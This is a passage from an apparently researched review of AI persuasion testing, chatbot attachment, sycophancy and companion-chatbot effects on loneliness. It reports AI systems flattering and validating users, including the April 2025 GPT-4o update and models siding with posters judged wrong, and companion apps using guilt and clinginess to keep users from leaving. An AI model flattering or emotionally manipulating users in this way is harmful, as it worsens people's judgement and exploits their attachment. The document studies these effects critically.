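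√(0.3 × 0.7/150 + 0.4 × 0.6/150) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The measured gap must exceed about 10.7 points to be significant, so the experiment would miss this real 10-point improvement more than half the time. But the wide error bars also weaken Kowal and colleagues' own conclusion. A higher estimate with that much uncertainty is a reason to run a larger experiment, and only slight evidence that the model had become more persuasive.

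Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 against the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and again places the model below the alert threshold. Neither model's document states the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how close the models came. An alert based on odds ratios would also depend partly on how persuasive the baseline cards were, as the finance results in Google's larger study showed.

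External testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. The apparent contradiction with the APE results could have several explanations. The testers had a slightly earlier version of the model and may have made different requests, and APE's results changed greatly with the amount of reasoning. The overall rate of harmful responses can also be low even if the model nearly always complies with one kind of harmful request.

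Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses manipulation against the critical level. Its section on how well the company's safeguards work covers cyberattacks and weapons, but not manipulation.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI used to have a risk threshold for persuasion but dropped it. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion among four risks to track. Under that version, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" on persuasion after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 "medium".

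In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

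OpenAI had some good reasons, since a single conversation rarely causes a disaster, the effect on opinions usually fades, and tests such as MakeMeSay were a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. But restrictions on campaigns don't help if a company's own assistant becomes more persuasive through ordinary training. Something like this may have happened that spring. Hackenburg and colleagues found the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate than the older one. Testing it on people before release could have detected the change, which people investigating misuse would have had no reason to look for.

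OpenAI still has some obligations after the removal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

Anthropic continues to study how Claude influences people but has not made persuasion a condition for release. In its October 2024 safety policy, the company acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but set no threshold because it believed researchers did not yet understand the ability well enough. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that 86% of participants in one of the company's studies followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that Claude had influenced their decision.

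The 86% alone doesn't measure Claude's influence, because some participants may have made the same decision without it. Following good advice is also sensible. The small number of participants who acknowledged Claude's role is more worrying for developers that rely on complaints to discover manipulation after release, because people can't report influence they haven't noticed.

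## How chatbots form emotional bonds with users

People can grow attached to a chatbot after a few weeks of short conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Several features of chatbots may contribute to such bonds, but researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

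### Features that encourage attachment

Chatbots are available at any hour, and some remind users of this with phrases such as "I'm here anytime". Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, connect constant availability with attachment theory, which describes how people come to rely on others for comfort and safety. A listener who is never busy may appeal especially to people who fear rejection. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of availability directly, for example by limiting some users to certain hours. The closest evidence is about repeated contact. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session. In Kirk and colleagues' work, the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random.

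Remembering earlier conversations seems to do little to strengthen people's bonds with a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that received summaries of earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference but found the chatbot no more likeable or engaging than the others did. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, they rated it about 3 points closer to a friend than the others did. A warm manner may partly substitute for memory, because people whose chatbot remembered nothing still rated the warmer versions 13 points more personalised. Memory can also discourage people from confiding. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) expected memory to make a chatbot more helpful emotionally but felt less protected when it was on.

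A companion chatbot's persona stays the same from day to day. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' use of companion chatbots, argues that this consistency can intensify attachment, and warns developers not to imply that the chatbot has needs the user must satisfy. The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on an experiment that varied only the persona.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent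 on it than text users, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. This difference is hard to interpret because voice itself changed how long people used the chatbot, so comparing people with equal usage means comparing somewhat different kinds of people.

Chatbots can also appear to confide in the user, for example by claiming to have had a bad day. People tend to confide in someone who has confided in them. Experiments reviewed in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) found that users revealed more about themselves after a chatbot's disclosures and were more satisfied with the conversation. The benefit depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

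Finally, users readily treat the program as a person, as ELIZA's users did. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said farewells such as "goodbye" or "ttyl" in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 12% of those with the wellness app Flourish, though they could have closed either program without a word. Individual differences matter too. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, though trust may be both a cause and a result of dependence.

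### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Validation is the feature with the clearest link to how companies train their models. A developer shows people two answers to the same message, asks which they prefer, and trains a reward model on the choices. The usual formula for these choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is an answer's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the first. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding. Two answers are equally well written, but answer A agrees with the user, which adds 0.5 to its score because people like agreement. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, people prefer A in about 62% of comparisons.

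Training can turn this mild preference into a strong bias in what the chatbot writes. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 148-fold. A chatbot that initially chose each answer half the time would then choose the agreeable one more than 99% of the time. Real training is less exact, and a reward for accuracy or good advice can counteract the effect.

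In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

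Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring the older version on 28 April. Sam Altman called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported.

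OpenAI's account is an early assessment by the company itself, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The failed checks are more informative, because a trial based on users' preferences can't detect a fault that users like. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

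Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one case, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

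Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference between sycophantic and critical advice on a seven-point scale.

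| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the label changed these effects on judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice. The sycophantic advice was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the difference.

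The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore measure the difference between the effects of approving and critical replies, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so becoming less willing to apologise was not necessarily a mistake. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem, but participants had less at stake.

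Participants rated the sycophantic advice 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave it. Developers count high ratings and repeat use as success, so a chatbot trained on users' honest ratings could end up giving them worse advice.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a chatbot actively seeks a relationship. They used a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the model as it works. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples that contrasted warm, personal replies with detached ones, and added it to the activations of an openly available Llama model:

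new activations = original activations + λ × v

The vector is v, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have its own experiences and showed a strong interest in the user. At λ = −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses. A prompt could have produced similar behaviour, but users can often undo a prompt by asking the chatbot to act differently. In simulated tests, such requests hardly affected the steered model.

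The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics. They measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and they measured wanting mainly by asking whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over.

Over the month, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less but want them more. In the first session, they rated these warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Sadness at the end of the week was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose over the month, while people felt less understood by the chatbot. Those who had talked to a warm version were also about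 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

After four weeks, people in the warm group were not measurably better off than those in the cold group. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects. Both groups used a chatbot, so the results don't show how people would have fared without one.

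Liking and attachment both peaked at a dose of about λ = 0.5 rather than at the strongest dose, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. When the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour, the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. Newer models scored higher than older ones, so ordinary assistants were approaching the level at which people became most attached.

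About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. That implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The evidence for growing attachment also rests largely on one question, and much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Some of that increase may reflect sadness about the ending, which is much milder than dependence.

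The trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery either. In tests of the steered model, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so some of the attachment may have come from the model agreeing with users. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot can be friendly in tone without endorsing everything its user does, but developers who train a chatbot to be warm may also make it more sycophantic.

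### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something by leaving.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" measured how often six companion apps used manipulative tactics when users said goodbye. The tactics appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 27% from Character.AI and 14% from Chai, an average of 37% across these five apps. They appeared in none of the replies from Flourish, the sixth app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

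To measure how a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye affects people, researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional company's app and said whether they would stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
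|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm in a role-played action | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

Hinting that there was something more to say worked best at keeping people in the conversation, and it worked equally well after five minutes and after 15. It made people curious but didn't make them enjoy the conversation more. When replies were clingy or forceful, some people stayed because they were angry and wanted to object. Others stayed out of politeness. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave.

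An extra minute or so is a small effect, and the researchers had told participants to wait for Jessie's reply. Such delays could add up if repeated every night, but nobody has measured whether the tactics keep working on people who have seen them before.

The harm to companies is also uncertain, because the experiment measured what people said about an invented app after reading one exchange. Participants thought a company whose chatbot wrote that it grabbed the user's arm deserved to be sued more than one whose chatbot gave a neutral farewell (37 versus 17 out of 100). The hint that kept people longest did not significantly harm the company on any measure, so a company that removed only the replies its customers complained about would probably keep it.

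The test doesn't show that companies wrote these replies deliberately. A model that plays a needy character may produce them because similar lines appear in fiction. The apps also most often used one of the least effective tactics, which suggests that nobody had carefully optimised their farewells.

### Tests of companion behaviour

Developers can check for such behaviour before release with automated tests. One such test, INTIMA, consists of 368 messages that Kaffee and colleagues based on Reddit users' accounts of their relationships with chatbots. In one message, the user says that only the chatbot truly understands them. A language model then checks the chatbot's replies for behaviour that reinforces companionship, including flattery, claims to have human feelings and attempts to prolong the conversation. It also checks for behaviour that maintains boundaries, such as pointing out that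 the chatbot is a program or encouraging the user to talk to other people.

In a 2025 test of four models, all of them reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma 3 did so the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 often resisted being treated as a person when users expressed love, but it set few boundaries when they revealed a vulnerability such as grief or loneliness. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in those cases.

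A higher boundary score isn't always better. When a user mentioned anxiety and depression, Phi-4 recommended a mental health professional, while Claude reassured the user that their feelings were valid. Someone who already has a therapist may need only the reassurance. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from a show of warmth, for example by testing whether a model challenges the user when it should. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they created the most immersive characters.

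Tests that use single messages also can't show how a relationship develops. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users made equally personal remarks after different histories. One user might have chatted only about work, for example, while another had confessed to feeling like a fraud. The models replied differently depending on the history, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. Most of these differences were still detectable after four turns of lighter conversation. A model that passes a test with isolated messages may therefore behave differently with a user who has confided in it.

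### Warmth and the incentive to keep users

There are good reasons to make a chatbot warm. People may tell it things they are too ashamed to tell anyone else, and it can comfort them at night or encourage them to see a doctor. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts even with the colder versions. The warm versions slightly improved their mood right after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) compared AI with human listeners and found that AI did better only among people who had chosen it. Talking to the AI still shifted the preferences of people who had not chosen it.

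Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, adverts and paid extras, so they benefit when users stay longer, even if the users don't. This incentive can shape a chatbot without the company intending any harm, if it simply keeps the versions that users rate highly or return to most often. Early ratings are a poor guide, because in Kirk and colleagues' study the warm versions lost nearly two thirds of their initial lead in engagement by the twentieth session. Collecting ratings after several weeks would correct some of this error, but a company would also have to measure whether users were better off.

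Designers could remove some of the pressure on users to stay without making chatbots less warm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends letting conversations end naturally and giving users clear ways to delete memories or leave without guilt. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the app Flourish, it let users leave without protest. It also sold no premium extras, but one app isn't enough to tell whether that was the reason.

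## Effects of companion use on loneliness and well-being

Lonely people have an obvious reason to talk to a companion chatbot. A survey could therefore find that users are lonelier than other people even if the chatbot had helped every one of them. At least three causal paths lead to the same correlation:

- Loneliness → chatbot use. Somebody without company looks for it in an app.
- Chatbot use → loneliness. Somebody spends evenings with an app that they would otherwise have spent with friends.
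- A change in life → both. Somebody moves to a new city, knows nobody there and has free evenings to chat.

Suppose users start at 60 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, non-users start at 40, and the chatbot lowers each user's loneliness by 5 points. Users are still 15 points lonelier than non-users, so a survey comparing the two groups would make the chatbot look harmful even though it helped.

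When an experiment randomly assigns people to use a chatbot, neither their loneliness nor an outside event such as a break-up affects who is assigned to use it. Studies that follow the same people for a year can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first, but a break-up could still have caused both changes. A single survey can't even show the order. The experiments are therefore the best evidence on cause, but the longest lasted only about a month.

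### One conversation and one week

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of several ways of spending 15 minutes. Participants rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale before and after the 15 minutes.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
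| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, with either the chatbot or the person. The groups were too small to show that the two worked equally well. The reported averages and test results imply that the true difference between them could be as large as 6 or 7 points in either direction, which is about the size of the effect. By the same calculation, the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was not statistically significant. The human partner was a stranger from the same survey site, so the study did not compare the chatbot with talking to a friend.

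In one of the researchers' later, much larger experiments, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It hardly changed with a chatbot that would only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People felt much more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 versus 25 out of 100), and feeling heard statistically accounted for most of the companion's advantage.

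Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have influenced their later answers, so De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 11 points (0.40 standard deviations) lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the arithmetic chatbot. This is good evidence that a warm conversation relieves loneliness more than a useless one, though some of the gap may have come from annoyance at spending 15 minutes with a program that didn't chat.

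In another experiment, people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions. The analysis covered the people who finished, 314 in the companion group and 362 in the control group. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, and the ratings after sessions were about 5 points lower than the control group's.

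The experiment shows repeated short-term relief from loneliness, but the relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before their sessions, while the control group's averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. If the benefit had built up, chatbot users should have started their sessions less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because participants found the daily questions caring.

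### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Researchers at the University of British Columbia tested for a lasting change in 296 first-semester university students, who had good reason to be lonely (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026, *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*). Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another wrote a single sentence in a journal, and the third chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in.

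According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the study and on day 15. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a fellow student and by about 2% among those who talked to the chatbot, Sam. Sam was no better than keeping a journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, had expected Sam to help about as much as a fellow student.

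Sam did improve the students' mood in the short term. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam also expressed more empathy than the fellow students did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Li thinks a lack of reciprocity does, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Students offered support more often to a human partner than to Sam, which fits this explanation.

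A fellow student can also become a friend or make somebody realise that other newcomers are lonely too. The trial can't separate these effects from the benefit of giving support. With only about 100 students in each group, it could also have missed a small benefit from the chatbot.

### A month of daily conversations

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. An early version of the paper reported that people were less lonely on average at the end, especially those who had used the more engaging voice. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

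The trial can't show whether chatbot use reduces loneliness, because every group used a chatbot. A fall in loneliness over the four weeks may have other causes, as the control group in the one-week experiment by De Freitas and colleagues illustrates.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. News reports paid most attention to this result, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Participants chose how much to chat beyond the daily minimum, so lonelier people may have chatted longer. The analysis adjusted for initial loneliness, but that only partly solves the problem, because someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both chat more and feel lonelier by the fourth.

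The associations were also small. When the researchers tested whether the link with usage depended on the topic of conversation, the largest coefficient was 0.05, roughly equivalent to a correlation of the same size. Every participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with a companion.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French experiment in which the treatment group was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, the treatment group's loneliness and depressive feelings rose and their life satisfaction fell. They also ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that 12,365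 adults took part in the experiment, and that the treatment group found the AI conversations pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can increase loneliness, because the trial randomly assigned a large number of people and included a group that didn't change its habits. The harm may still be slight, because a trial this large can detect very small effects. According to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. That would move a person of median loneliness to about the 52nd percentile.

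It's also unclear which part of the task caused the harm. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which could make people slightly less inclined to go out. But being told to discuss personal matters every day could have the same effect without any AI. A group that kept a diary, like the one in the student trial, would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from that of the daily discussion.

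*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week experiment with a representative American sample. Over the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social interactions. When people could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. Feeling understood seems to relieve loneliness during a conversation, but it may also make friends, who sometimes disagree or answer late, seem disappointing.

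### Two weeks without AI

The experiments above gave people a chatbot to talk to, often one they would not have chosen. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

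These participants mostly used ChatGPT for purposes other than company. 84% of them used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
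| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small: it would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

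The experiment suggests another possible cause of loneliness, unrelated to emotional bonds. Asking an assistant for help can replace small requests that give people a reason to talk, such as asking a parent for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In written comments at the end, 7.7% of the people who had gone two weeks without AI said they had turned to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from it. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. Another 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives, so the average effect probably comes from a minority.

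The break's effect on loneliness was unrelated to how much time people had spent with AI each day, although heavy users should have benefited most if the cause was AI replacing requests for help from other people. The effect was larger among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, which is plausible, but people who adopted ChatGPT early may differ from others in many ways.

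These results call for caution, partly because participants knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. But they didn't report a better mood, as they probably would have if they had simply wanted to give flattering answers about the break. About 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the treatment group, who could earn an $80 bonus instead of $5.71. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the data to correct for the difference in dropout. The extension also didn't cover phones. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but they relied on participants' own reports for other assistants.

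The larger effect two weeks later is hard to interpret. Only 442 people answered that survey, and the margins of error are wide enough that the effect may not have grown. People in the treatment group said they were still using AI less, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared showed no significant difference from the control group. If the effect lasted, renewed contact with friends is a more likely explanation than continued avoidance of AI.

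### A year of ordinary use

Only observational studies have followed users for longer than a few weeks. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Participants answered questions four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

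Folk and Dunn found that the direction of the link between social chatbot use and loneliness depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

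The broader measure is more stable, so it may miss short-lived changes that a single question detects. But a single question also produces more random error, and the researchers, who had not planned these analyses in advance, urge caution. The results fit a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, but no single measure showed both steps.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. It measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

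None of these measures directly predicted well-being a year later, once the analysis adjusted for initial well-being and later use. The paper's conclusion that sustained use predicts lower well-being rests on indirect links. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive users at that point spent less time with other people and reported lower well-being. The indirect effect through time with people is the product of two associations:

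−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations

The first number links chatbot use to time with people, and the second links time with people to well-being. Both are small, so their product is tiny. The researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey. People who became depressed that spring might have stopped seeing friends and started using chatbots more, which would produce the same numbers. The high dropout rate adds to the uncertainty, because people who used the chatbots intensively at the start were less likely to return.

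The weakest evidence on cause comes from a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, published by Zhang, Zhao and others in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Of these users, 237 also shared their chats. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48), and this link was stronger among those who revealed more about themselves (interaction −0.38). Stanford University (2026) calls the second result striking because confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being.

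Zhang and Zhao suspect that confiding in a chatbot doesn't help because the chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional subjects. But people in distress also have more to confide. If someone tells a chatbot about their divorce, the divorce is more likely than the conversation to have caused their low well-being. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly encouraging some users to discuss personal matters and others to discuss films.

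The survey is more useful for showing how studies can miscount companion users. Only 12% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet about half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or partner. A study that grouped people by their stated main reason would miss many who treat the chatbot as a companion.

### Why the results conflict

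The experiments seem to disagree about whether chatbots relieve loneliness, have no effect on it or make it worse.

| Experiment | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | A chatbot for arithmetic and grammar | Lower straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week, daily chats | Answering questions only | Lower straight after most chats |
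| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks, daily chats | A one-sentence journal | No lasting benefit |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks, daily chats | Life as usual | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Lower without AI |

The timing of the questions explains much of this. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after a chat, whereas the longer trials asked about loneliness after weeks of use. The same person can show both results. If a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two of their 16 waking hours, their average for the day falls by 0.75 points. But if they also see less of their friends, and this makes them 1 point lonelier all day, they end up 0.25 points lonelier on average, even though every chat made them feel better.

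The comparison group also affects what a trial can detect. The student trial compared a chatbot with a journal, so if writing about oneself every day makes people lonelier, it would have done so in both groups and the trial would have missed the effect. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots has the same limit. The French trial avoided it because its control group didn't take up a new daily task.

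A chatbot's effects may also depend on whether people chose to use it. In the research on emotional support described earlier, AI did better than human listeners only among people who had chosen it. The French participants were told to have personal conversations with an AI, so an average harm among them doesn't prove that companion apps harm people who choose to download them.

PsyPost describes a study in which students who talked to Replika became less lonely than students who relied on standard psychological support activities. They also became less socially anxious and more confident in social situations. This contradicts the student trial with Sam, unless Replika encouraged users to practise social skills in a way Sam did not, or the support activities were less engaging than keeping a journal.

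In a better trial, researchers would recruit lonely people who want a companion chatbot and give one to a random half of them for at least six months. They would ask participants about loneliness at random times of day instead of straight after a chat, and record how often participants met their friends. The results so far suggest that the average effect would be small.

### Attachment and addiction

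Researchers also disagree about what to call the bond between a person and a chatbot. Many papers use "attachment" and "addiction" for anything from liking an app to being unable to stop using it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* that a 2026 review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 original studies against stricter definitions.

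In psychology, an attachment bond has four parts. The person wants to stay close to somebody, turns to them for comfort when distressed, relies on them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Behavioural addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite serious harm. Talking to a chatbot every night because it is calming does not by itself meet either definition.

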